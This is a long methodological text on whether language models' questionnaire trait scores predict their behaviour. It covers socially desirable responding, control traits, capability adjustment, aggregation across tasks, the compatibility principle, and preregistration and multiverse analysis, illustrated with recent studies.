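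Questionnaires can make the desirable answer less obvious by offering a choice between two equally flattering statements about different traits. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, compared this format with ordinary ratings. Nine models each played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly changed scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but for only four with paired statements.

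The matched pairs recovered the characters' intended profiles less accurately than the ratings did, although most correlations with those profiles were still at least .50. Part of the loss may come from using 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings. Because the experiment instructed models to flatter themselves, it doesn't show how much matched pairs would change their usual answers. Okada and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and the remaining shift.

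### Control traits

A *control trait* is one that should not predict the behavior but is open to the same distortions as the trait under study. For example, someone testing whether racism scores predict housing recommendations could also measure conscientiousness, which should have nothing to do with the neighborhoods a model recommends. If conscientiousness correlated with the racial gap in those recommendations as strongly as racism does, but in the opposite direction, that would suggest a common cause, which could be capability if more capable models give more desirable answers on both questionnaires.

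The control trait score needs to be about as reliable as the main trait score and to vary about as much between models. Otherwise, it could fail to predict the behavior only because it is noisy or differs little from model to model. A small sample also makes the comparison imprecise. Suppose that across 25 models, the main trait score correlates .40 with the behavior, the control correlates .10 with it, and the two trait scores correlate .50 with each other. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of .30 runs from about −.07 to .67.

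Researchers can use control traits to detect common causes other than capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) examined 37 behaviors, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that models that did well on some tended to do well on others. If an honesty score reflects only this general tendency to behave well, a kindness score should predict honest behavior about as well as the honesty score does.

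A researcher can also use a control task, which the trait score should not predict. Wang and colleagues used the retail tasks as a control for their safety benchmarks. After they adjusted for capability, no safety score's partial correlation with success on those tasks exceeded .23 in absolute value. Their study could detect only large correlations, so this is only weak evidence that the benchmarks measure something distinct.

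### When adjustment removes too much

Adjusting for capability can also understate how well trait scores predict behavior. Suppose more careful training makes models both more capable and more honest. If honesty scores correlate .50 with honest behavior, and each correlates .60 with capability, the partial correlation is (.50 − .36)/(1 − .36), or about .22. The adjustment removes differences in honesty that came from the same training as the differences in capability.

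Character can also affect capability. In the BIG5-CHAT study, models trained to be more conscientious did better on reasoning tests. A careful model might score higher on a benchmark because it checks its work, so comparing only models with equal scores would hide part of the effect of being careful.

Adjusting for capability can create a link that wasn't there. Suppose benchmark scores depend on carefulness and model size, which are unrelated, and larger models take more risks. If the carefulness score and risk-taking each correlate .6 with the benchmark but not with each other, the partial correlation is −.36/.64, or about −.56. Among models with equal benchmark scores, the more careful ones tend to be smaller, so they also take fewer risks. The partial correlation was the same size in the earlier example, where capability hid a link. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by the partial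 correlation alone, so they need a reason to believe that capability affects the trait score and the behavior, and not the other way around.

It makes sense to report both the ordinary and the partial correlation, because they suit different uses. A company that has only questionnaire scores can use the ordinary correlation to predict behavior, whatever causes that correlation. If the company already has benchmark results, it needs the partial correlation to see what the questionnaire adds to them.

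### Models that fail the format

Researchers often leave out models that don't give usable answers, which can also distort the measured link between trait scores and behavior. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* left out Centaur for this reason. Song and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of the recognition test and Gemma 3 4B out of the persona experiment because those models often failed to answer.

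Suppose a model gives usable answers when its capability and its willingness to comply add up to a high enough total. If capability and willingness are unrelated across all models and the researcher keeps the half with the highest totals, the two will correlate about −.47 among the models that remain, because a model low in one stays in the study only if it is unusually high in the other. A trait score that reflects capability could then correlate with behavior that reflects willingness, such as giving way to users.

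Keeping failed attempts in the data can also make an incapable model look safe. AgentHarm gives a model a high safety score if it refuses a harmful task, but also if it tries and fails. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, at .89, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. Its safety score doesn't show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed. Recording refusals, failed attempts and unreadable answers separately would show this.

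Researchers can also test how much the missing models might matter. Two models that Wang and colleagues wanted to include in the comparison with disguised requests could not complete AgentHarm, which requires models to use software tools. The researchers filled in every possible pair of scores for these two and recalculated the partial correlation, which stayed between .46 and .78. But when they gave both models a safety score of .90, the interval from resampling developers widened to −.22 to .90.

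## Combining many behaviors into one criterion

Several of the weakest links described so far are between a broad trait and a single game or kind of question. *Aggregation* means averaging behavior over many occasions, prompts or tasks before relating it to a trait score. Psychologists argued for years about how much this helps, and most of their arguments also apply to language models.

### Epstein's reply to Mischel

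Mischel's correlations of .20 to .30 led many psychologists to doubt that broad traits were useful. In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that most studies behind those figures had measured behavior on only one or a few occasions. He compared a single act to a single item on a test, which nobody expects to be reliable.

Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* describes the four studies that Epstein offered as evidence. In one, people reported their emotions every day for a month. For six pleasant emotions, the average correlation between the first day and the second was .36. When Epstein averaged each person's odd days and even days separately, the two averages correlated .88. Correlations between single days were also erratic, at −.04 for self-punishment and .81 for discharging tension. After averaging, most were between .70 and .90.

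In two other studies, differences between people also became more stable as the number of days of observation increased. In one, a friend or other peer recorded each person's sociable and impulsive behavior for 14 days. In the other, researchers recorded objective measures for 12 days, ranging from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor.

These figures show how well behavior on some days predicts the same behavior on other days, not how well a questionnaire predicts it. In Epstein's fourth study, scores on personality questionnaires correlated substantially with behavior averaged over 14 days. In later research, people recorded their behavior many times in daily life, and their Big Five scores correlated with their average behavior at between .42 and .56.

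Averaging didn't help equally with everyone. Epstein also calculated a separate reliability for each person's pleasant emotions, and it ranged from .13 to .95.

### How averaging raises a correlation

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* observations when any two of them have an average correlation of ρ:

reliability of the average = k × ρ / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With Epstein's .36 and 14 days in each half of the month, the formula gives .89, almost exactly the .88 he found.

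A similar formula applies to the correlation between a trait score and an average of *k* tasks. If *r*(1) is the average correlation between the trait score and a single task,

r(k) = r(1) × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

To see why, suppose each task's results are z-scores. The covariance between the trait's z-score and the sum of the tasks is *k* × *r*(1). The variance of the sum is *k*, for the tasks themselves, plus *k*(*k* − 1)ρ, for the correlations among them. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the formula.

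Suppose a trait score correlates .20 with a typical task, and the tasks correlate .15 with one another.

| Tasks in the average | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | .20 |
| 5 | .47 | .35 |
| 10 | .64 | .41 |
| 20 | .78 | .46 |
| 50 | .90 | .49 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .52 |

The ceiling is *r*(1)/√ρ, which is .20/√.15, or about .52. Most of the gain comes from the first ten tasks, because each new task removes less noise than the one before. Averaging also can't turn a near-zero correlation into a large one. If the trait score correlated only .05 with a typical task, the ceiling would be .13.

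In a many-models design, this gain increases power substantially. With 25 unrelated models, the chance of detecting the link rises from 16 percent with one task to about 64 percent with 20. The number of unrelated models needed for 80 percent power falls from 194 to about 35, and writing 19 more tasks is much easier than finding about 160 more models.

Before averaging results across tasks, the researcher has to put them on the same scale. Card choices run from 0 to 32 and the share of dilemmas on which a model gives way runs from 0 to 1, so a plain average of the two would depend almost entirely on card choices. Converting each task's results to z-scores across models gives the tasks equal weight. The researcher also has to reverse the scores on tasks where a higher result means less of the trait.

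The higher correlation applies only to the average of the 20 tasks. The trait score still correlates .20 with any single task, so averaging doesn't help an operator predict what a model will do in one particular situation.

### Occasions and situations

In 1982 Walter Mischel and Philip Peake objected that Epstein had mostly averaged the same behavior over different days. Such averages can show that a person has stable habits, but a trait such as conscientiousness is supposed to connect different behaviors in different situations. A student who always comes to class on time may still have a messy room.

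Mischel and Peake studied 63 students at Carleton College using 19 measures of conscientious behavior, such as class attendance and neatness. Averaging each measure over several occasions made it much more stable over time, but the average correlation between different measures rose only from .08 to .13.

These data also support a version of Epstein's view. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of 19 measures that correlate .13 with one another has a reliability of about .74. One conscientious behavior predicts another very weakly, but the average of all 19 can distinguish more conscientious students from less conscientious students fairly well. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right.

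Krahe reports that Gifford (1982) compared the two kinds of averaging. Scores on a questionnaire about friendliness and seeking company correlated more strongly with a criterion that combined several kinds of sociable behavior than with one that combined repeated observations of a single kind.

The benefit of combining behaviors depends on whether they have something in common. In 1982, Moskowitz observed children for eight weeks and recorded five behaviors related to dominance, such as giving commands, and five related to dependency, such as seeking help. For dominance, the average of four behaviors predicted the fifth better than any one of them did. The dependency behaviors had little in common even after averaging, although a psychologist had grouped them under one name.

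If the tasks in a set are unrelated to each other, ρ is zero and so is the Spearman-Brown reliability, no matter how many tasks there are. The researcher can still calculate an average and label it "recklessness", for example, but an average from new tasks of the same kind would be unrelated to it. Averaging can also hide a relationship between the trait and a single task. If a trait score correlates .40 with one of 20 unrelated tasks and zero with the rest, its correlation with the average is only about .09.

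A study that combines tasks should report how strongly they correlate with one another across the cases it compares. A positive correlation is necessary but doesn't prove that the tasks all measure the intended disposition, since differences in capability could also produce it.

Mischel also objected that averaging over situations hides stable patterns. Suppose one model gives in to users on medical questions but not on political ones, and another does the reverse. Their average sycophancy scores could be identical. Someone building a medical assistant would learn more from the scores on medical questions alone than from the average.

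### Repeats, prompts and tasks

Researchers can average a language model's behavior in three ways, and each removes a different source of variation:

- Repeating one prompt removes random variation in sampling.
- Using different prompts for the same task also removes the effects of a particular wording or example.
- Using different tasks also reduces the influence of any one task, so the average comes closer to a general disposition.

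Repeated runs of the same scenario are the easiest to add, but they quickly stop helping. Suppose a model gives impulsive advice on 90 percent of runs in half of the scenarios of a certain kind and on 10 percent of runs in the other half, for an average of 50 percent. If the researcher runs one scenario a thousand times, the estimate will be close to either 90 or 10 percent, far from the average. Running each of 20 randomly chosen scenarios once takes a fiftieth as many runs and gives an estimate of the average with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

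The same problem affects correlations. Suppose that a general disposition accounts for 15 percent of the variance in single responses across models. Tendencies specific to one task account for 25 percent, reactions to a particular prompt for 40 percent, and random sampling for 20 percent. For a model's average over several responses, the variance is

.15 + .25/number of tasks + .40/number of prompts + .20/number of responses

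where each number is a total for that model. If the trait score correlates .20 with a single response, and only because of the general disposition, its correlation with the average is .20 divided by the square root of this variance.

| What the researcher averages | Responses per model | Correlation with the trait score |
|---|---|---|
| A single response | 1 | .20 |
| One prompt, repeated 1,000 times | 1,000 | .22 |
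| One task with 20 prompts | 20 | .30 |
| 20 tasks with one prompt each | 20 | .46 |
| 20 tasks with one prompt each, repeated 50 times | 1,000 | .47 |
| 20 tasks with 50 prompts each | 1,000 | .50 |

Repeating one prompt a thousand times barely improves on a single response. The usual reliability check wouldn't reveal the problem, because two sets of 500 repeats would correlate almost perfectly. Both sets would measure how each model reacts to that prompt, which is mostly not what the researcher wants to know.

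Twenty prompts are enough if the claim concerns only one task. Task-specific tendencies are then part of what the researcher wants to measure, and the average of 20 prompts has a reliability of .93, compared with only .50 for a thousand repeats of one prompt. But a claim about carefulness in general needs several tasks. Contreras's 20 prompts, for example, all called for a reply to an ordinary user, so they could not show how models behave in games or when using software.

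The percentages are invented, and researchers have to estimate their own. They can run a small trial in which several models complete a few tasks, with several prompts per task and several runs per prompt. If most of the variance lies between prompts, they should write more prompts and run each one fewer times.

### Matching the breadth of the question to the behavior

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that attitudes predict behavior well only when the two measures match. The measures can match in action, target, context and time. Their argument, now known as the *compatibility principle*, implies that broad scores should predict broad averages of behavior and specific questions should predict specific acts.

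In a well-known example, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) measured 244 women's attitudes related to birth control and asked them two years later whether they had used birth control pills. Attitude toward birth control in general correlated only .08 with use of the pill. The correlation was .32 for attitude toward the pill, .53 for attitude toward using it, and .57 for attitude toward using it during the next two years.

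In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked students about their attitude toward religion and about 100 religious behaviors, such as praying and attending services. Attitude correlated about .14 on average with single behaviors but more than .60 with the total. These figures imply that the behaviors correlated less than .05 with one another on average. A total of 100 behaviors can therefore be predictable even when the behaviors are only very weakly related. However, the students reported their own behavior, which probably raised the correlations.

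Studies of language models, including the one by Kocielnik and colleagues, often break this rule by comparing a Big Five score with a single task. An average across many different tasks would be a fairer test of the Big Five. Narrow questions about a card game would probably predict such an average poorly, just as a woman's attitude toward the birth control pill may be only weakly related to her views on medicine in general.

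The right criterion therefore depends on what the score is for. A bank that wants to know whether a model will approve risky loans should ask the model specifically about loans, then test its decisions on many different loan applications. A developer who claims that one model is generally more cautious than another needs to average behavior across lending, medical advice, software and other areas.

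### From questionnaire statements to thousands of scenarios

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used many more situations than any study described so far. The researchers began with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped statements that couldn't apply to giving advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and reworded the remaining 161. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to do so.

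Google's Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. In each one, a user asks for advice on choosing between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people reviewed every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,357 that all three approved. The reviewers rejected 8 percent of the original scenarios. When the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements as a test, the rejection rate rose to 87 percent, so the reviewers were evidently paying attention.

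For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better action. The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered every scenario 20 times at temperature 1, which gave about 47,000 answers per model. The models wrote free-form advice, but the prompt told them to commit to one action. Gemini 3 Flash labeled the action that each answer favored, and a check of 100 labels found no errors.

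Models matched people's choices more often when the models were larger and the people agreed more strongly with one another. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in a summary for Google Research, report that the large models matched the human choice almost perfectly when all ten people agreed. When 80 to 90 percent of the people agreed, the best models chose the majority's action in just over 80 percent of scenarios. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance.

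In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

Each model was also much more consistent than the group of people. Even when the human choices were almost evenly divided, a model usually chose the same action in more than 90 percent of its 20 answers, though different models often chose different actions. Most of the variation in a model's advice was therefore between scenarios, so a researcher with a limited budget would do better to run more scenarios than to repeat each one 20 times.

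#### The gap between self-report and advice

The models also rated their agreement with the reworded statements from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with advice in scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people had agreed. They left out the clearer cases because a model might give the socially accepted answer there whatever its usual tendency.

All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of these scenarios. This contrast is hard to interpret because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. Gemini wrote the scenarios, and making the impulsive option a little more attractive in each one would have raised how often every model recommended it without changing any self-ratings.

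The order of the models is better evidence about whether trait scores predict behavior, because it doesn't depend on how tempting the scenarios are on average. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked on the corresponding behavior. This failure is harder to attribute to the study's design than a weak correlation with one card game, because the criterion averaged over many situations, the ratings and the advice concerned the same statements, and people had confirmed that the two matched.

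However, the study compared only 25 models, several of them from the same families, so it could easily miss a moderate correlation. Its scenarios were also all requests for advice. A model that tells a user to book a trip immediately may not be as hasty when it handles money itself.

A researcher could use the same data to test the compatibility principle. Each statement has about 15 scenarios, so the researcher could correlate the models' ratings of one statement with their advice in its own scenarios and with their advice in scenarios based on other statements about the same trait. If the ratings contain information about specific behaviors, the first correlation should be higher.

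### Tasks that every model performs alike

In the 2018 paper where they named the reliability paradox, Hedge, Powell and Sumner gave people seven standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Almost everyone is slower when the word and the color conflict, so the effect is easy to reproduce. But the reliability of the tasks' measures ranged from 0 to .82 and was low for most.

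The paradox follows from the definition of reliability. Suppose a group of models gives way to users in about 95 percent of dilemmas, with a true standard deviation of 2 percentage points between models and measurement noise of 4 points. The reliability is 2²/(2² + 4²), or .20, even though every model has a strong tendency to give way. If the researcher changes the dilemmas so that the true standard deviation rises to 12 points and the noise stays the same, the reliability rises to .90.

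More measurement can help when the models differ slightly. Averaging 16 comparable sets of dilemmas would raise reliability from .20 to .80. Laboratory researchers can rarely test people for that long, but running a model on thousands of dilemmas costs little. More testing won't help if every model gives way every time, because there are no differences to measure.

The scenarios on which all ten people agreed are a likely example. In these, the large models nearly always chose the same action as the people, and so agreed with one another. Such scenarios are useful for checking whether a model gives acceptable advice, but they add almost nothing to a ranking of large models. The scenarios on which people were divided are more useful for ranking because the models' advice differed.

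Research on people supports this approach. Krahe describes a distinction between *strong situations*, in which rules or social pressure leave little choice, and *weak situations*, in which people can act as they like. Monson and colleagues found in 1982 that introversion and extraversion scores predicted behavior better when people were under little pressure to act either way. For a language model, a prompt that demands the highest score or orders the model to obey the user is a strong situation. A request that allows several reasonable responses leaves more variation for a trait score to predict.

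## Fixing the criterion tasks before the data are seen

Averaging over many tasks is a fairer test of a broad trait, but it also gives the researcher more decisions to make. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing which tasks correlate with the trait scores can find a link where none exists. Researchers can guard against this with *preregistration*, which means publishing a dated record of the study's hypotheses, tasks, exclusions and analyses before collecting the data.

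### How many chances a study has

Han and colleagues' study has six traits and five outcomes, which makes 30 tests. If no trait predicts any behavior, an average of 1.5 tests will be significant at the .05 level by chance. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − .95^30, or about 79 percent.

Decisions about how to run the study add to this. Three system prompts, three temperatures, two ways of scoring each task and two exclusion rules give each test 36 versions. That makes 1,080 tests in all, and about 54 of them would be significant by chance alone. Many versions would give nearly the same result. But even if the 36 versions of a test are equivalent to only three independent ones, reporting the most significant version of each test raises the expected number of false findings from 1.5 to about 4.3.

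The scoring rule alone can change a conclusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on social media reposts. A statistical model that predicted whether a message would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100 percent of the time, mainly because so few messages do. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the same data explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A sycophancy researcher could similarly score a language model by the share of dilemmas on which it gives way, or by whether it gives way on more than half.

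Contreras correlated the five traits from the new questionnaire with the Big Five across 25 models, which gave 25 correlations. At least four were between .42 and .53 in absolute value, above the usual significance threshold of .40. Chance alone would produce about 1.25 above that threshold. The largest correlation, between boldness and extraversion, had a *p* value of about .006. Contreras then applied a Holm correction, which compares the smallest *p* value with .05 divided by the number of tests, here .002, and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. None of the correlations passed. The link between boldness and extraversion would have looked like a solid finding if the paper had reported it alone.

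Such corrections sharply reduce statistical power when there are few models. Dividing the .05 significance level by 30, for 30 tests, raises the smallest significant correlation among 25 unrelated models from .40 to about .60, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of .40 falls from 51 percent to about 11 percent. A researcher who names one main test in advance can keep the .40 threshold for that test.

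### Cheap runs and unreported pilots

A researcher can pilot a task on models in an afternoon without anyone else knowing, whereas a pilot with people takes longer and leaves records of recruitment and payment. At the price Kocielnik and colleagues paid for their queries, running a new version of a card game 20 times on each of 25 models costs about a dollar. A researcher who tries ten unrelated tasks and keeps the best one has a 40 percent chance of finding a significant correlation even if trait scores are not linked to behavior on any of them.

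If a researcher chooses a task because it correlated with trait scores in a pilot, rerunning the study on the same models can't show whether that correlation was luck. When a psychologist repeats a study with new people, a lucky correlation usually disappears. But a model's average scores hardly change from one week to the next, so a lucky correlation across 25 models will appear again when the researcher reruns them. Registering the task between the pilot and the rerun makes the result look confirmed without testing it on any new models.

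#### When a model scores the behavior

Using a model as a judge gives researchers more choices to make. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use that term for false conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. It resembles *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but it affects the data themselves, and a study can suffer from both.

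Baumann and colleagues had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain are further right on economics than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. This is not very surprising, because there were at least 90 combinations for each hypothesis.

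The results for honest researchers are more worrying. Picking a reasonable model and prompt at random led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time for the most capable models and 50 percent for the smallest. Some of these errors are minor, such as when one set of labels gives a *p* value of .04 and the other .06. But errors also occurred far from the significance threshold, and no style of prompt reliably prevented them.

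The finding bears directly on criterion tasks that a model scores, although labeling texts isn't the same as testing traits. The researcher should register the judge, its prompt and its settings for these tasks, and have people label a sample. In the labeling study, analyses that used only 100 human labels gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 percent for analyses that used uncorrected model labels. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises a related concern about studies in which models stand in for human participants.

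### What to write down

A useful registration is specific enough that two people could follow it and get the same result. The table shows what a registration might contain for an invented study of risk-taking.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion tasks, and why they express the trait | 20 tasks with a safe and a risky option, in areas such as lending, medicine and software. Neither option is plainly correct, so the choice can reflect a taste for risk. |
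| Expected direction | Models with higher risk-taking scores choose the risky option more often. |
| Scoring | Share of risky choices over 10 prompts per task, with refusals and unreadable answers counted separately |
| Combining tasks | A z-score for each task across models, then a plain average of all 20 |
| Models | 55 named models chosen for low similarity, with exact versions and a two-week testing period |
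| Exclusions | Any model with unreadable answers to more than 20 percent of items or prompts |
| Main analysis | One correlation between the trait score and the average behavior |
| Smallest correlation of interest | .40, because with a weaker one, the model with the higher score would be the riskier of two less than 63 percent of the time |
| Result that counts as no link | A 90 percent confidence interval entirely between −.40 and .40 |

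Researchers need to give a reason for the direction they expect because almost any result can seem sensible afterward. Suppose conscientiousness scores correlate with the number of cards a model turns over in the gambling game. A researcher could explain a negative correlation by saying that conscientious models are careful, or a positive one by saying that they follow the instruction to aim for the highest total.

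### Deciding in advance what counts as no link

A nonsignificant correlation may only mean that the study had too few models. To conclude that any link is too weak to matter, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, say .20, and tests whether the true correlation is below .20 and whether it is above −.20. If both tests are significant at .05, any link is probably weaker than .20. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −.20 and .20 gives the same answer.

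Equivalence tests need large samples. The table gives the number of unrelated models needed for an 80 percent chance of concluding equivalence when the true correlation is zero.

| Smallest correlation of interest | Unrelated models needed |
|---|---|
| .20 | 212 |
| .30 | 93 |
| .40 | 51 |

With 25 models, an observed correlation of exactly zero has a 90 percent interval from about −.34 to .34, so it could not rule out a true correlation of .30.

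Researchers can use human data to choose the smallest correlation of interest. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review by Dang, King and Inzlicht, which found that people's self-reports and behavioral measures of the same quality correlate between about 0 and .20, in areas including self-control and risk preference. It would be odd to call a model's self-reports useless for falling short of a standard that people don't meet. But the intended use is often a better guide. A company choosing the safer of two models may have no use for scores that correlate at .20 with behavior, because choosing by them would be right only 56 percent of the time.

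In Contreras's study, the mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. This would have counted as evidence that the average link is negligible if the registered limit had been .20, but would have been inconclusive if it had been .10. The limit should therefore be chosen before the data are seen.

The registration should also state whether the limit applies before or after correcting for noise. The human ratings were only moderately reliable, so an observed correlation of .18 would be about .27 with perfectly reliable ratings. An average correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a link for one trait, such as verbosity.

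### How one registered plan worked out

Contreras registered the study on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, and later published a list of every departure from the plan.

Contreras recorded the exclusion rules in advance, which left no opportunity to drop models because their results were inconvenient. The rules excluded any model that refused more than 40 percent of the items, gave the same answer on every run to more than 60 percent of them, or became unavailable during data collection. No model met any of these conditions. The highest refusal rate was below 0.1 percent, and every model varied its answers to every item.

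A rule about the model judges mattered more. Contreras had decided that the judges' ratings could serve as the main evidence for a trait only if the correlation between judges was at least .65. It was .83 for guardedness and .66 for verbosity, but only .53 for responsiveness, .48 for boldness and .32 for deference. Responsiveness was also the only trait for which self-reports clearly correlated with the judges' ratings, so the rule applied to the study's most striking positive result.

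Contreras added a count of refusal phrases after the initial analyses. The count correlated .39 with self-reported guardedness, which was nearly significant, but −.42 with human ratings of guardedness. Contreras therefore did not interpret the first correlation, which could have been mistaken for evidence that self-reports predict caution.

#### Tasks written for different traits

The registration could not specify which prompts would test which trait, because the five traits came from a later factor analysis of the questionnaire answers. Contreras took the 20 prompts from a pool written for the 12 topics that the questionnaire covered, then assigned four to each trait.

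Contreras also departed from the plan in choosing the number of traits. The plan was to use parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that explain more variation than factors in random data would. This suggested 19 factors, many of them small groups of items with little in common except their format. Contreras instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. The strict model planned for confirming them scored .53 on a measure of fit, below the registered minimum of .90, and a more flexible model scored .65. Contreras therefore describes the five traits as exploratory.

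This left open whether to score a trait on its own four prompts or on all 20. For responsiveness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .18 with all the prompts but −.42 with the four written to bring it out. The correlation for guardedness also changed sign, from negative to positive. The four-prompt results are too noisy to trust, but someone looking for a particular answer could have picked whichever set gave it.

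A second registration after the factor analysis could have fixed both the assignment of prompts and the main analysis. There was time for one because the human raters started more than two weeks after the models had finished responding.

#### Models that changed after registration

Contreras had to drop Falcon 3 10B, K-EXAONE and Step-3.5-Flash because of access problems, and replaced them with GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash to balance the range of sizes within families. This replaced models from three separate developers with models from two developers already in the sample, which made the cases less independent.

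The swap also affected the study's one sizable correlation with human ratings, which was between self-reported and human-rated verbosity. Most of that correlation came from GPT-5.4 Nano, an unusually terse model that wasn't in the original plan. Nothing suggests that Contreras chose it for this effect, but the result's dependence on it is another reason to treat the result as tentative.

Other departures from the plan were harmless. Contreras had planned to calculate trait scores from answer probabilities for the seven models that make them available, but averaged 30 runs instead so that every model was treated the same way. Scores from the two methods correlated at .999.

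### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Some decisions have no single right answer. In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs every combination and reports all the results. Registering the list in advance prevents the researcher from leaving out options that give unwelcome results.

Contreras published enough results to build a small example for responsiveness. The table shows how five measures of behavior correlated with the same self-reports.

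| Measure of behavior | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|
| Human ratings, all prompts | .18 |
| Human ratings, four targeted prompts | −.42 |
| Model judges' ratings, all prompts | .53 |
| Density of headings, lists and bold text | .09 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | −.41 |

A researcher free to choose the measure could have reported a significant link in either direction. The full set has a median of .09 and no consistent sign.

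Because the analyses use the same models, five similar results are not five independent pieces of evidence. To test them together, the researcher can shuffle the trait scores among the models thousands of times and repeat every analysis after each shuffle. The *p* value is the share of shuffles in which the median correlation across the analyses is at least as far from zero as the median from the unshuffled scores.

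A multiverse analysis is useful only if the options it includes are sound. The ratings of the four targeted prompts had a reliability of about zero, and formatting and exclamation marks were at most weakly related to how responsive people found a model. Agreement among the judges was below the registered minimum. Setting minimum standards for every measure in advance would have left only the correlation of .18. Baumann and colleagues likewise recommend reporting results across several models and prompts, but they also advise choosing ones that label accurately.

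### Testing on models released later

Journals and review platforms offer a stricter form of preregistration, the *registered report*. Reviewers assess the plan and agree in principle to accept the study before the results exist. Hommel and Arslan (2025) used this format to test whether a language model can predict how people's answers to different questionnaire items will correlate. The model's accuracy was .71 in earlier work but .59 on the new items in the registered study, so the method still worked, but the earlier figure was too optimistic.

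Peer Community In, which organized the review, gave the plan its Level 6 rating for control of bias, meaning that none of the data existed before the plan was accepted. A study of released models can't offer quite the same assurance, because even if nobody has recorded the models' answers, anyone with access can get nearly the same ones at any time.

Testing models that developers release after the registration date solves this problem, because outside researchers can't have run a pilot on them. The researcher registers the questionnaire, the tasks, the scoring and a rule for choosing models, such as taking the first general-purpose model that each developer releases in the following year. If earlier results suggest a direction, the researcher can also register a one-sided test. With 25 unrelated models, this lowers the smallest significant correlation from .40 to .34 and raises the chance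 of detecting a true correlation of .40 from 51 to about 63 percent.

New models are related to old ones. If a chance result in the pilot depended on three Claude models, the next Claude model may show it too, so models from developers that weren't in the pilot make a better test. Developers might also train new models on the published questionnaire and tasks. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a registration service that keeps their dated plan private until the study is finished.

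### When plans have to change

Developers often withdraw or update models, so a fixed list may not last until the study is run. Besides the three models that Contreras replaced, several others changed version between the plan and the study. A registration can include a ranked list of substitutes, preferably from developers not yet in the sample, and the researcher can then report the main result with and without the substitutes. Models with downloadable weights are safer choices because a researcher can keep a copy.

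A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows which tasks express a trait in language models, so fixing the tasks early could commit a study to poor ones. Hofman and colleagues accept that registration can't turn a bad measure into a good one, and they propose registering in two steps. In their template for prediction studies, researchers first record the question, the outcome, the exclusions and the measure of success. They then develop their statistical model freely on one part of the data, and record the final model and any changes to the original plan before testing the model on the rest.

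The same approach would suit trait studies. A researcher could use ten models to develop the tasks, register the final versions, and then test whether trait scores predict behavior in other models.

Hofman and colleagues also asked six doctoral students to predict depression in teenagers from survey responses. They first gave the students data with the outcomes shuffled, so the students could examine each variable but not how the variables were related. A trait researcher could likewise have a colleague shuffle the behavior scores among the models. The shuffled data would still show whether a task produces enough variation or nearly every model gives the same answer, but not whether the trait score predicts behavior.

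Students in the trial also found it hard to commit to a plan. Several needed reminders to make definite choices before they continued. When the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing final test, three of the six described making changes and using the test data again. That would turn the final test into another round of development. Researchers in a trait study would be doing the same if they revised the tasks after a null result and reran the same models. The revised tasks may well be better, but showing that trait scores predict behavior on them would require another set of models.
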